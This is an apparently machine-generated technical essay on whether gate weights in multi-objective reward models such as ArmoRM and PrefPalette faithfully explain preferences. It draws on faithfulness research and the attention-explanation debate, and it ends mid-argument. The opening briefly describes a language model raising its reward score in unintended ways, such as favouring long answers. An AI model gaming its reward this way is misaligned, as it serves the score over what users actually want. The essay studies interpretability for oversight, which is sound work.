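# Whether mixture gating coefficients explain reward model preferences

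## How a gated reward model compares two responses

A reward model gives a response to a prompt a score for how much people would prefer it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The score normally comes without an explanation, which is a problem because a language model can learn to raise its score in ways that nobody wanted. The usual example is a reward model that favours long responses, which teaches the language model to write at length whatever the question.

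Some developers have tried to make the reasons for a reward model's preferences part of its design. Their models score each response on several named objectives, such as correctness, safety and verbosity, and combine the scores in a weighted sum. A small network, the gate, computes the weights from the prompt. Developers call this design a mixture of experts, after an older design in which a gate divides work among several sub-networks, and they call the weights gating coefficients. The weights can be read directly, but whether they explain why one response beat another depends first on how the model arrives at a preference.

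The best-documented example is ArmoRM, the Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. Its weights, code and objectives are public. It topped the RewardBench leaderboard at its release in 2024, but *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) lists it 24th as of September 2025. Researchers still use it, probably because few other open reward models have named parts. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) builds training preferences from pairs of its objectives. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) includes it among five reward models tested for social bias, and *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) uses its scores on single objectives to measure how strongly two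 objectives correlate across a language model's responses. Nadaf (2026) treats it as the "stress test" for the tools in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining the insides of reward models.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

Most reward models learn from pairs. An annotator sees two responses to one prompt and marks the better one. The model scores each response separately, so training needs a rule that turns two scores into a probability, and the standard rule is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. Write $R(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that the annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

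$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-[R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2)]\big)}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a probability of one half of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's probability to about 0.73, and a lead of 3 raises it to about 0.95. Training minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's actual choice. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing, and a score from such a model means little unless it is compared with another score for the same prompt.

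### Stage one: nineteen objective scores

ArmoRM starts from a reward model of this kind. Its backbone is Llama-3 8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model from Meta, which Dong and colleagues had trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. Wang, Xiong and colleagues removed its output layer and froze the rest. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$, the backbone produces a feature vector $f(x,y)$, the hidden state of its final layer at the last token. This vector has 4,096 entries, according to the configuration file from RLHFlow, the group that released the model.

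A single linear layer turns the features into objective scores:

$$r = W^{\top} f(x,y)$$

Here $W$ has 19 columns, one for each objective, and $r_i$ is the response's score on objective $i$. Wang, Xiong and colleagues fitted $W$ by minimising the squared distance between $r$ and annotators' ratings. Their general formula allows training to adjust the backbone too, but for ArmoRM they adjusted only $W$. This stage is therefore a linear regression on stored features, which they ran on a CPU with a standard solver.

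The "absolute rating" in the name refers to the data for this stage. Many preference datasets begin as ratings on a scale, which developers then convert into pairs with a winner and a loser. After this conversion, a pair of responses rated 1 and 5 looks the same as a pair rated 2 and 3. Wang, Xiong and colleagues wanted to keep that difference, so they trained on the original ratings from eight datasets.

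| Source dataset | Rated examples | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | helpsteer-helpfulness, helpsteer-correctness, helpsteer-coherence, helpsteer-complexity, helpsteer-verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | ultrafeedback-overall-score, ultrafeedback-instruction-following, ultrafeedback-truthfulness, ultrafeedback-honesty, ultrafeedback-helpfulness |
| BeaverTails-30k | 30,000 | beavertails-is-safe |
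| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | code-complexity, code-style, code-explanation, code-instruction-following, code-readability |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | prometheus-score |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | argilla-overall-quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | argilla-judge-lm |
| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | none of its own; adds ratings to ultrafeedback-instruction-following |

About 200 annotators in the United States, engaged through the data company Scale AI, rated the responses in the HelpSteer dataset (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023). They scored each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes, without comparing it to other responses. The guidelines define correctness as the presence of all pertinent facts without errors, and coherence as consistency and clarity of expression. Complexity is intellectual depth, ranging from what anyone with a basic command of the language could write to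 what requires an expert, and verbosity is the amount of detail in the response. The helpsteer-verbosity score therefore predicts a human judgement about detail, not a word count.

GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, rated the responses in UltraFeedback. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, showed it four responses to an instruction at once, gave it a written standard for each score, and asked it to score each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness and explain its scores. Honesty here means expressing uncertainty where the model that wrote the response lacks knowledge. GPT-4 gave each response an overall score in a separate request, along with a written critique. Wang, Xiong and colleagues do not name the raters for the remaining datasets, but the title of the CodeUltraFeedback paper describes an "LLM-as-a-judge dataset", one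 rated by a language model.

To merge these sources, Wang, Xiong and colleagues rescaled every rating to lie between 0 and 1, counting "safe" in BeaverTails as 1 and "unsafe" as 0. They kept very similar objectives separate, such as helpfulness in HelpSteer and in UltraFeedback, or HelpSteer's correctness and UltraFeedback's truthfulness, because different judges had applied different rubrics. A response from HelpSteer has only HelpSteer's five ratings, so the regression skips the other fourteen objectives for that response.

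### Stage two: the gate and the verbosity correction

To rank two responses, the model must combine each response's 19 scores into one. Wang, Xiong and colleagues considered fixed weights too rigid, so they used a gate that sets the weights according to the prompt. They wanted safety to count heavily when a prompt could easily draw an unsafe answer, and helpfulness to dominate when the prompt asks for help with a maths problem, where safety hardly matters.

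The gate is a neural network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units each. Its only input is $f(x)$, the backbone's hidden state at the last token of the prompt. In a backbone of this type, the hidden state at any position depends only on the text up to that position. Computing $f(x,y)$ therefore also produces $f(x)$ without extra computation, and the response cannot affect $f(x)$. The gate ends in a softmax, a function that converts any list of numbers into non-negative weights that sum to one, and outputs one gate weight $g_i(x)$ for each objective.

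There was a snag. Most of the objective scores rise with verbosity, and a sum with non-negative weights has no way to subtract that tendency out again. Before applying the gate, Wang, Xiong and colleagues therefore correct each score:

$$r'_i = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

In this formula, $r_{\text{verbose}}$ is the score on helpsteer-verbosity, and $\lambda_i$ is a constant chosen so that the corrected score $r'_i$ has zero Spearman correlation with $r_{\text{verbose}}$ on the reference data, UltraFeedback. Spearman correlation compares rankings and ignores the size of the numbers. The correction removes the link to verbosity across UltraFeedback as a whole, but because $\lambda_i$ is the same for every prompt, it may correct too much or too little for a particular kind of prompt.

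The final score is the weighted sum

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r'_i(x,y)$$

This second stage trains only the gate and a scaling number, $\beta$, while the backbone and linear layer stay frozen. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss on ten datasets of preference pairs. The largest is UltraFeedback, with 340,000 pairs; others include HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and PRM-Phase-2, which contains step-by-step maths data. The scaling number multiplies the difference between the two final scores and starts at 100. It is needed because ratings scaled to between 0 and 1 produce small differences. With $\beta$ at 100, a lead of 0.05 gives a 0.99 probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred, compared with 0.51 without $\beta$.

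None of the ten datasets contains labels for the right weights. People rated responses on some of the objectives, but nobody rated how much honesty, for example, should count when a prompt asks for legal advice. The gate is trained only on which response was preferred, so it learns whichever weights help the preferred responses score higher, given the 19 objective scores.

### Both responses get the same weights

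The gate has only the prompt as input, and two competing responses answer the same prompt. They therefore receive identical gate weights. Subtract one final score from the other and the weights come out as common factors:

$$R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2)=\sum_{i} g_i(x)\,\big[r'_i(x,y_1)-r'_i(x,y_2)\big]$$

Swapping the two responses reverses the preference but leaves every gate weight unchanged, so the difference between winner and loser must come from the score gaps between the responses. Much of the argument over whether the weights explain anything stems from this fact.

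The verbosity correction complicates the bookkeeping a little. Written in terms of the uncorrected scores, the final score is $\sum_i c_i(x)\, r_i(x,y)$. For every objective except verbosity, the effective coefficient $c_i$ is just the gate weight $g_i$. For verbosity it is

$$c_{\text{verbose}} = g_{\text{verbose}} - \sum_i \lambda_i\, g_i$$

and this can be negative even though no gate weight ever is. The contribution of an objective to a comparison is its effective coefficient multiplied by the score gap on it, and the contributions add up exactly to the gap in the final score.

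In an invented example with three objectives, the gate weights are 0.5 for helpfulness, 0.4 for safety and 0.1 for verbosity. The correction constants are 0.6 for helpfulness, 0.25 for safety and zero for verbosity itself. The effective coefficient for verbosity is therefore 0.1 − (0.30 + 0.10) = −0.30. Suppose response A leads response B by 0.10 on helpfulness and 0.20 on verbosity, and the two tie on safety. Helpfulness adds 0.05 to A's relative score and verbosity subtracts 0.06, so B wins by 0.01. A reader who saw only the gate weights would have seen a positive weight for verbosity, the smallest of the three.

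Wang, Xiong and colleagues give a real example in ArmoRM's model card, the page that accompanies the released weights. The prompt, from HelpSteer's validation data, asks for synonyms of "beautiful", and the response is a bare list of words. On HelpSteer's scale from 0 to 4, the model predicts 2.8 for helpfulness, 2.9 for correctness, 3.5 for coherence, 1.4 for complexity and 1.3 for verbosity. The human ratings were 3, 3, 4, 2 and 2, so every prediction is too low, but by less than a point. The three largest effective coefficients, ignoring sign, are 0.199 for code-complexity, −0.109 for helpsteer-verbosity and 0.079 for ultrafeedback-instruction-following. The minus sign comes from the correction. It is odder that the largest coefficient is for code complexity, since the prompt is about English vocabulary.

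The formulas allow one more rearrangement. Every objective score is a linear function of the same feature vector, so a weighted sum of them is too. With $w_i$ for the $i$-th column of $W$,

$$R(x,y) = v(x)^{\top} f(x,y), \qquad v(x)=\sum_i c_i(x)\, w_i$$

For any single prompt, ArmoRM is an ordinary reward model with one linear output, and the gate determines the output vector $v(x)$. This also makes ArmoRM hard to analyze with interpretability tools. Nadaf built *reward-lens* around the single fixed direction in feature space along which an ordinary reward model measures quality, but ArmoRM has a different direction for each prompt. By default, the library uses the average of the 19 objective directions and ignores the gate.

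### Three claims under one word

"The weights explain the preference" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another. For example, suppose a prompt asks for something dangerous, and the model prefers a response that refuses over one that complies. The largest gate weight is on beavertails-is-safe.

Someone may mean that the model gives safety a lot of weight for prompts of this kind. The gate weights are the right evidence for this claim about the prompt because they depend only on the prompt. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) also uses prompts to interpret a related kind of reward model, whose experts have no names in advance. To describe an expert, it collects the prompts that give the expert its highest routing weights (the equivalent of gate weights) and has a language model summarise what those prompts have in common, without giving it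 any responses.

The claim may instead be that safety decided this comparison, because the refusal won through its lead on beavertails-is-safe. The score gaps then matter as much as the weights. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) make this point about mixture-of-experts reward models generally in *Beyond Routing Weights*, writing that routing weights reveal only "which prompts an expert receives, not how it judges responses". Their method ranks examples by the routing weight multiplied by the absolute difference between the expert's two scores, which is the size of a contribution as defined above.

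The third possible meaning is that something in the refusal's text, perhaps its warning, polite tone or shortness, caused the model to score it higher. Neither weights nor contributions can establish this, because both take the objective scores as given. The name beavertails-is-safe identifies the ratings the regression was fitted to match, but not what changes the score on a new response. Finding that out takes an experiment, such as rewriting the refusal in a different tone and scoring it again. All 19 scores also come from one shared feature vector, which is some reason to be cautious about reading the names literally.

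Wang, Xiong and colleagues use more than one of these meanings when they argue for interpretable reward models. In one example, safety gets more weight for risky prompts than for maths prompts, which describes how the weights depend on the prompt. Elsewhere they imagine a high score that is 40% due to helpfulness and 60% due to length, a breakdown that would let a developer spot a bias towards long answers. Those percentages are shares of a score, and the gate weights alone are not enough to calculate them.

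### Faithful and merely plausible

Language processing researchers judge explanations like these by their plausibility and faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the model's output. An explanation can have either property without the other. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the program's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge will rely on it.

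In the synonyms example, the coefficient is faithful as a report of the arithmetic, because ArmoRM did multiply the code-complexity score by 0.199, but hardly anyone would find it a convincing explanation of why one list of synonyms is better than another. People expect a heavy weight on safety for a dangerous prompt, so that weight will persuade them whether or not safety had much effect on the result. Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness because people who don't already know how the model reached its output can only judge whether an explanation sounds right, and anyone who did know wouldn't need the explanation.

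Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that when developers describe a model as interpretable by design, they are making a claim that has to pass the same tests as an explanation attached to a black box afterwards. This warning applies to ArmoRM, since its design is the main reason for thinking that its weights explain anything. Jacovi and Goldberg expect any explanation to be wrong in some cases, because it is simpler than the process it describes. A single counterexample therefore proves little, and they would rather measure how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs. By that standard, gate weights could be a good guide to ArmoRM's preferences on some kinds of prompt and a poor one on others.

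## The case that gate weights explain preferences

The case for reading gate weights as explanations starts with ArmoRM's architecture. The final score is the sum of the corrected objective scores, each multiplied by its gate weight, so no later layer can cancel a weight or hide its effect. Proponents also argue that the objectives have meaningful names, that the weights change with the prompt as a person's priorities would, and that developers can adjust the weights.

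### An exact sum

A developer who wants to know why an ordinary reward model preferred one response has to estimate the reason from the model's inputs and outputs. Tools such as LIME and SHAP alter the input many times and score each part by its estimated effect on the output. These estimates can be fragile. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) added faint noise to an image of a handwritten digit. The classifier's probability for its answer changed by at most 0.0001, but the explanations from several popular tools changed considerably.

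A gate weight does not need to be estimated, because the model uses it directly to compute the score. If the weight on an objective rises by 0.01 and nothing else changes, the final score gap between two responses changes by exactly 0.01 times their corrected score gap on that objective. The scaling factor β multiplies every term equally, so it does not change any objective's share.

The argument is strongest for very small weights. The ratings behind each objective run from 0 to 1, so two responses will rarely differ by much more than 1 on any objective, and a weight of 0.001 limits that objective's contribution to roughly 0.001. Nadaf, who ran ArmoRM on about 695 pairs of responses from RewardBench, puts its scores on a scale of 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 4 to 10 for an ordinary reward model of similar size. On that scale, an objective with a weight of 0.001 could decide the preference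 only when the two responses score almost the same, so a reader can usually rule it out from the weight alone. Verbosity is the exception, because the correction gives it an effective coefficient even when its gate weight is zero. A large weight doesn't show that an objective mattered, because the score gap it multiplies may be tiny.

### Names that come from ratings

Wang, Xiong and colleagues fitted ArmoRM's linear layer to ratings of named attributes, such as honesty, so each number in the model's sum already had a name. Without those names, the sum would not explain much. Anyone who doubts the honesty label, for example, can compare the model's honesty scores with GPT-4's ratings on responses left out of the regression.

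Other interpretable reward models lack components that are labelled in advance. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) introduces SARM, which passes a language model's hidden states through a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses them as a large set of features with only a few active at once. The reward is a weighted combination of those features. SARM saves money because it needs no ratings on separate qualities, but somebody has to work out afterwards what each feature stands for. Reward models with unnamed experts have the same problem. ArmoRM gets its 19 labels from ratings that others had already collected, though this doesn't establish how far the labels can be trusted on new responses.

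### Weights that follow the prompt

People judge different kinds of text by different standards. Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *PrefPalette*, connect this to cognitive science research on multi-attribute decision making, in which people break an option into attributes and weigh them according to context. Humour matters much more in stand-up comedy than in a news report. A gate lets a reward model make this adjustment, which it couldn't do with fixed weights.

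Wang, Xiong and colleagues similarly wanted safety to dominate for risky prompts and helpfulness for maths prompts. They also hoped that people could check whether a reward model reaches its judgements the way humans do. But the safety example describes how the weights should behave, and their paper gives no measured weights for risky or maths prompts. The one worked example on the model card gives code complexity a large coefficient on a question about synonyms, which isn't encouraging.

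Benchmark results show that ArmoRM's gated design loses little accuracy, and probably gains some. On RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two responses, ArmoRM scored 89.0 overall, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its backbone. Most of the improvement came in reasoning (86.4 to 97.3) and in the harder chat questions (65.1 to 76.8), while accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 99.4 to 96.9. A reward model can therefore be interpretable without being less accurate overall. The scores are weaker evidence that the gate has learned sensible priorities, because ArmoRM also differs from the older model in its objectives and training data.

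### The precedent of self-explaining neural networks

The most careful defence of this kind of design predates ArmoRM by six years. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola begin with linear regression, which they consider interpretable for three reasons: its inputs are things that somebody observed, each coefficient gives the size and direction of an input's effect, and the effects simply add up. They then make two changes. Interpretable concepts replace the raw inputs, and a neural network chooses the coefficients afresh for each input:

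$$f(x)=\theta(x)^{\top}h(x)=\sum_i \theta_i(x)\,h_i(x)$$

Here $h_i(x)$ is the degree to which concept $i$ is present and $\theta_i(x)$ is its coefficient. They call the result a self-explaining neural network. Substituting ArmoRM's corrected objective scores for $h$ and its gate weights for $\theta$ in the formula gives ArmoRM's final score.

The formula alone does not make a model interpretable. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola write that if nothing constrains the coefficients, the model is "surely no more interpretable" than any other deep network. For example, if there is only one concept and it always equals 1, the output is just $\theta(x)$, an arbitrary neural network. In less extreme cases, the coefficients may change so quickly from one input to the next that a coefficient read at one input can't be used to predict how the output changes when the concept changes slightly.

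They therefore require the coefficients to be stable. For every input $x_0$ there must be a distance $\delta>0$ and a constant $L$ such that

$$\|x-x_0\|<\delta \;\Rightarrow\; \|\theta(x)-\theta(x_0)\|\le L\,\|h(x)-h(x_0)\|$$

In other words, near any given input, the coefficients may change by no more than a fixed multiple of the change in the concepts. To encourage this, training adds a penalty,

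$$\big\|\nabla_x f(x)-\theta(x)^{\top}J^h_x(x)\big\|$$

where $J^h_x$ is the matrix of derivatives of the concepts with respect to the input. The first term is how the output really responds to a small change in the input. The second is how it would respond if the coefficients were constants. When the two agree, the model behaves locally like the linear model it resembles.

The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly in the experiments. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 99.11% without it and 98.7% at the strongest setting tested. Another experiment used COMPAS, a dataset of defendants' details and the reoffending risk scores that a company's program gave them. For two people who differed only in the variable for race, the model trained with the penalty gave more consistent explanations than the one trained without it.

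ArmoRM's gate meets the stability condition for responses to the same prompt. Such responses receive identical weights, so the left-hand side of the inequality is zero and the inequality holds for any $L$. For a fixed prompt, the model is exactly linear in its objective scores, however different the responses are. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola require only approximate linearity in a small neighbourhood. For comparisons between responses to a single prompt, this is probably the best argument that the gate weights behave like real coefficients.

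There is no such assurance across different prompts. ArmoRM's second stage minimises only the Bradley-Terry loss, with no penalty for unstable weights, so a prompt and a close paraphrase could in principle receive quite different weights. For inputs that cannot vary continuously, such as text, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola propose taking a finite sample, finding each input's near neighbours, and recording the largest ratio of change in coefficients to change in concepts. The experiments in ArmoRM's paper measure only accuracy, but a developer could run this test on the model with paraphrased prompts.

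In a self-explaining network, an explanation is defined as the set of pairs $(h_i(x),\theta_i(x))$, each concept's value together with its coefficient. Gate weights correspond to the coefficients, so even in the theory most favourable to them, they are only half of the explanation.

### Weights that can be edited

A developer who dislikes a model's priorities and can see them as numbers can try changing the numbers. Wang, Xiong and colleagues call a model that allows this steerable. In their hypothetical example, a score is 40% helpfulness and 60% length, and the developer could reset the model to judge only helpfulness. Neither percentage comes from ArmoRM, and their paper reports no experiment in which they edited the weights.

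Editing can also test an explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set one coefficient at a time to zero, measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell, and checked whether the concepts with the highest relevance scores caused the largest falls. With most neural networks, it isn't clear what removing a feature would mean. To remove part of an image, for example, an experimenter has to paint over it with black or some average colour, and the network may react to the paint. In an additive model, setting a coefficient to zero removes its term. Setting one of ArmoRM's gate weights to zero removes that objective's corrected score from the comparison and leaves the other terms unchanged.

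SARM's developers likewise say that a user can reweight its unnamed features to change the model's preferences. In both cases, the developer knows exactly how an edit changes the formula but is less certain how it changes which responses win. Wang, Xiong and colleagues found that scores on most of ArmoRM's objectives rise with verbosity, so a model reset to 100% helpfulness could still reward length through the helpfulness score.

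### Later models with a gate

Two reward models adopted the gate within months, and neither did so mainly for the sake of explanation. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, keeps ArmoRM's 19 objectives, its verbosity correction and its prompt-only gate, but predicts a range of possible scores for each objective where ArmoRM predicts one. The aim is to represent disagreement between people, which a single number averages away. For each objective, the Quantile Reward Model (QRM) estimates 19 quantiles, from the score that 5% of ratings would fall below to the score that 95% would fall below. The gate then combines them one quantile at a time:

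$$Q_{\text{mix}}(\tau)=\sum_m g_m\,Q_m(\tau)$$

where $Q_m(\tau)$ is quantile $\tau$ of objective $m$. Dorka writes that the weights "determine the contribution" of each objective's distribution to the final one.

QRM's formula averages quantiles, so the result is not a mixture, though Dorka calls it one. Suppose one objective is certain to score 0, another is certain to score 1, and each has a weight of one half. A mixture would give 0 half the time and 1 half the time, whereas the formula always gives 0.5. A gate weight in QRM is therefore a multiplier in a sum, as in ArmoRM, rather than the probability that the model judges a response on a given objective, so the exact-sum argument also applies at every quantile. QRM scored 91.2 on RewardBench's four main categories, just ahead of ArmoRM's 90.8. Dorka claims better interpretability in his conclusion, but he credits it to the extra information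 in the distributions, not to the weights.

The second adopter is URM, introduced in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024). URM predicts the mean and spread of a normal distribution for each of five qualities: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. On the model's Hugging Face page, Lou and colleagues describe its gate as inspired by ArmoRM. They trained the gate on about 80,000 preference pairs with everything else frozen. A second version of URM uses fixed weights, and they call the gate unnecessary after removing it from the first version with little loss of accuracy. They still value separate qualities because these help to distinguish real helpfulness from length. One of their two training methods treats the five qualities as statistically independent, which is a bold assumption given how closely ArmoRM's objectives track verbosity.

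Developers of some newer models do use the weights as explanations. In the sparse mixture-of-experts models that Wang, Mu and colleagues criticise, developers use routing weights to explain which kinds of prompts an expert specialises in. PrefPalette makes a stronger claim for its weights and, unusually, compares them with human judgements.

### PrefPalette and its human check

PrefPalette predicts which of two comments on a Reddit post received more votes from its community, or subreddit. Each subreddit has its own norms, and Li and colleagues wanted a model that would reveal them. They chose 19 attributes. Nine concern style and manners, such as verbosity, sarcasm and politeness. The other ten come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of basic human values, such as security, power and stimulation.

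The first step was to train a small model to recognise each attribute. Llama 3 405B, a large language model, rewrote real comments at five levels of an attribute while keeping the meaning and the other attributes as constant as possible. With 100 comments from each of 680 subreddits, this produced 340,000 rewritten comments per attribute and 680,000 pairs in which one comment shows more of the attribute than the other. The small models learned to pick the comment with more of the attribute, with at least 98.4% accuracy on rewritten comments held back from training.

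A preference model then combines the attributes. For each comment, an attention mechanism compares the hidden state of each attribute model with a hidden state for the post and comment together, and a softmax turns the results into 19 weights, $\alpha_i$, that sum to one. The final score can be written as

$$P(x,y)=w^{\top}h(x,y)+\gamma\sum_{i=1}^{19}\alpha_i(x,y)\,w^{\top}h_i(y)+b$$

where $h(x,y)$ is the hidden state for the post and comment, $h_i(y)$ is the hidden state of attribute model $i$, and $w$, $\gamma$ and $b$ are learned. To describe a whole community, Li and colleagues average each weight over its comments.

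This is still a sum, but the weights have less control over the score than in ArmoRM's formula. The term $w^{\top}h(x,y)$ scores the text directly and isn't tied to a named attribute, so the model can prefer a comment for reasons that the attribute weights don't show. The weights also multiply hidden states, not scores for how sarcastic or verbose a comment is. Li and colleagues drop the attribute term at random during training, in up to 80% of cases by the end, so that the finished model can run without the attribute models, in which case it computes no attribute weights.

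PrefPalette predicted the winning comment 84.9% of the time, averaged over 45 subreddits. A simpler version, which Li and colleagues consider close to ArmoRM in concept, added attribute scores to the text and reached 84.0%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model given no training on the communities, reached 57.9%. Many of the average weights look sensible. Verbosity has its greatest influence in r/AskHistorians, where moderators expect long, well-sourced answers. Sarcasm has its greatest influence in r/MaliciousCompliance, which collects stories of people following bad orders to the letter. Other weights are harder to explain, such as the high weight on empathy in r/dataisbeautiful, a forum for charts.

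The attribute lists are less useful for explaining single comparisons. Li and colleagues print several examples with the three most influential attributes beside each. In r/humor, the same three attributes, with identical scores, appear beside a comparison that PrefPalette got right and one that it got wrong. It is also easy to give an explanation that fits the community but not the listed attributes. Li and colleagues credit the model with emphasising empathy and supportiveness in an example from r/confession, but the attributes printed beside it are stimulation, directness and hedonism.

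To test the weights more formally, Li and colleagues returned to r/AskHistorians and chose the two attributes with the highest weights and two with low weights. For stimulation, security and power, four trained annotators compared 100 pairs of comments per attribute on a five-point scale, and the researchers correlated the majority ratings with the community's preferences. For verbosity, the fourth attribute, they counted characters and added a second subreddit where verbosity has a low weight.

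| Attribute | Subreddit | Weight in PrefPalette | Measured by | Correlation with community preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | r/AskHistorians | High | Character count | 0.12 |
| Stimulation | r/AskHistorians | High | Annotators, 100 pairs | 0.10 |
| Security | r/AskHistorians | Low | Annotators, 100 pairs | −0.04 |
| Power | r/AskHistorians | Low | Annotators, 100 pairs | −0.06 |
| Verbosity | r/HighQualityGifs | Low | Character count | −0.06 |

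Li and colleagues say these results confirm that the weights reflect real relationships between attributes and preferences, and they attribute the small correlations to the many factors that shape a preference. The pattern matches their prediction in every row. But 100 pairs is a small sample for effects of this size. If stimulation had no relationship with preference, a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.10 would still occur about one time in three. The 95% confidence interval for stimulation's correlation runs from roughly −0.10 to 0.29, which includes the values for security and power. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.10 from zero would take nearly 400 pairs.

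A larger sample would strengthen the claim that the weights describe what matters in a given context. If readers of r/AskHistorians really do favour stimulating comments, a high weight on stimulation there is a reasonable summary of their priorities, and there is more reason to take the weights seriously in communities that nobody has checked. A larger sample still wouldn't show what the model used to make its predictions, because the correlation is between a quantity from annotators and one from Reddit users, and doesn't involve the model. Stimulating comments are often long, and the correlation would still be 0.10 for a second model that ignored stimulation and rewarded length.

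To find out which attributes PrefPalette uses, someone would have to change one attribute of a comment, such as stimulation, leave the rest alone, and see whether the score moves. Li and colleagues already have suitable comments, which Llama 3 rewrote at five levels of each attribute. They used these to train and test the attribute models. Scoring them with the full preference model, one community at a time, would show whether the attributes with high weights are also the ones that change the score.

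## The case against, from the dispute over attention weights, and the reply

Language processing researchers had a very similar argument about attention weights in 2019 and 2020. Attention weights, like gate weights, are non-negative numbers that sum to one and multiply the terms a model adds together, and many researchers had presented them as showing the model's reasons. The models in that dispute are tiny by current standards, so the findings about particular models are mostly of historical interest. The tests are still useful because a developer could run nearly all of them on a reward model's gate.

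### What an attention weight multiplies

Attention condenses a text of any length into one vector. An encoder turns each word $t$ into a vector $h_t$, the word's hidden state. A small trained function gives each hidden state a score, a softmax converts the scores into weights $\alpha_t$, and the model adds up the hidden states in those proportions. In the classifiers at the centre of the dispute, only one more layer follows:

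$$\hat y=\sigma\Big(\theta^{\top}\sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)=\sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t\,\theta^{\top}h_t\Big)$$

where $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability. Researchers usually display the weights as a heatmap, with darker shading on the words with larger weights. If a classifier calls a film review negative and the darkest word is "waste", it is tempting to conclude that "waste" produced the verdict.

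In the right-hand form of the equation, each word adds its weight multiplied by a single number, $\theta^{\top}h_t$. These classifiers therefore had an exact sum much like the one proponents cite for ArmoRM, but it didn't settle the question. A heatmap shows the weight but not the number it multiplies, and that number depends on more than word $t$. The usual encoder was a BiLSTM, which reads the text in both directions and carries information from word to word. The hidden state at any word, whether "waste" or "the", can therefore contain information about any part of the review.

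### Two requirements for an explanation

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) sets out two requirements for attention weights to be faithful explanations. The weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance. Different weights should also produce a different prediction, because otherwise they would explain the original prediction just as well. Critics later called these requirements consistency and exclusivity.

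Jain and Wallace trained classifiers for seven two-way decisions, such as whether a film review is positive or whether a hospital discharge summary carries the diagnosis code for diabetes. They also trained models for question answering and natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Most of their conclusions concern BiLSTM encoders. For comparison, they trained models with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately.

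They tested consistency against two measures. A word's gradient is the rate at which the output changes for a small change in the word's input, with the attention weights held fixed. Its leave-one-out score is the change in the output when the word is deleted. They ranked the words in each text by each measure and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Where a cell below has two figures, they are averages for the two classes.

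| Dataset | Decision | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, separate words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Positive or negative film review | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.30 / 0.31 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Baseball or hockey post | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.05 / 0.14 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| Anemia | Acute or chronic anaemia | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.42 / 0.44 | 0.81 / 0.81 |
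| CNN | Missing name in a question about a news story | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

A τ of 0.08 means that attention and gradients put only about 54% of word pairs in the same order, when chance would give 50%. Some of the disagreement could be noise, since a long text contains many unimportant words whose order hardly matters. But the same noise should affect gradients and leave-one-out scores, and these agree with each other better than attention agrees with either, by more than 0.2 on average. Jain and Wallace don't treat gradients or leave-one-out scores as the truth about importance, and they admit that nobody has established how high the correlation should be.

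Agreement is much closer when the encoder handles each word separately. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the encoder mixing information between words before attention weights them. A heatmap then displays the weights as if no mixing had happened.

Jain and Wallace tested exclusivity by changing only the attention weights in a trained model. They first shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In one negative film review, where the original weights emphasise "waste", the median change in probability was 0.006. Across the datasets, they found many texts in which one word had a large weight but shuffling still made little difference to the output.

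They then searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged:

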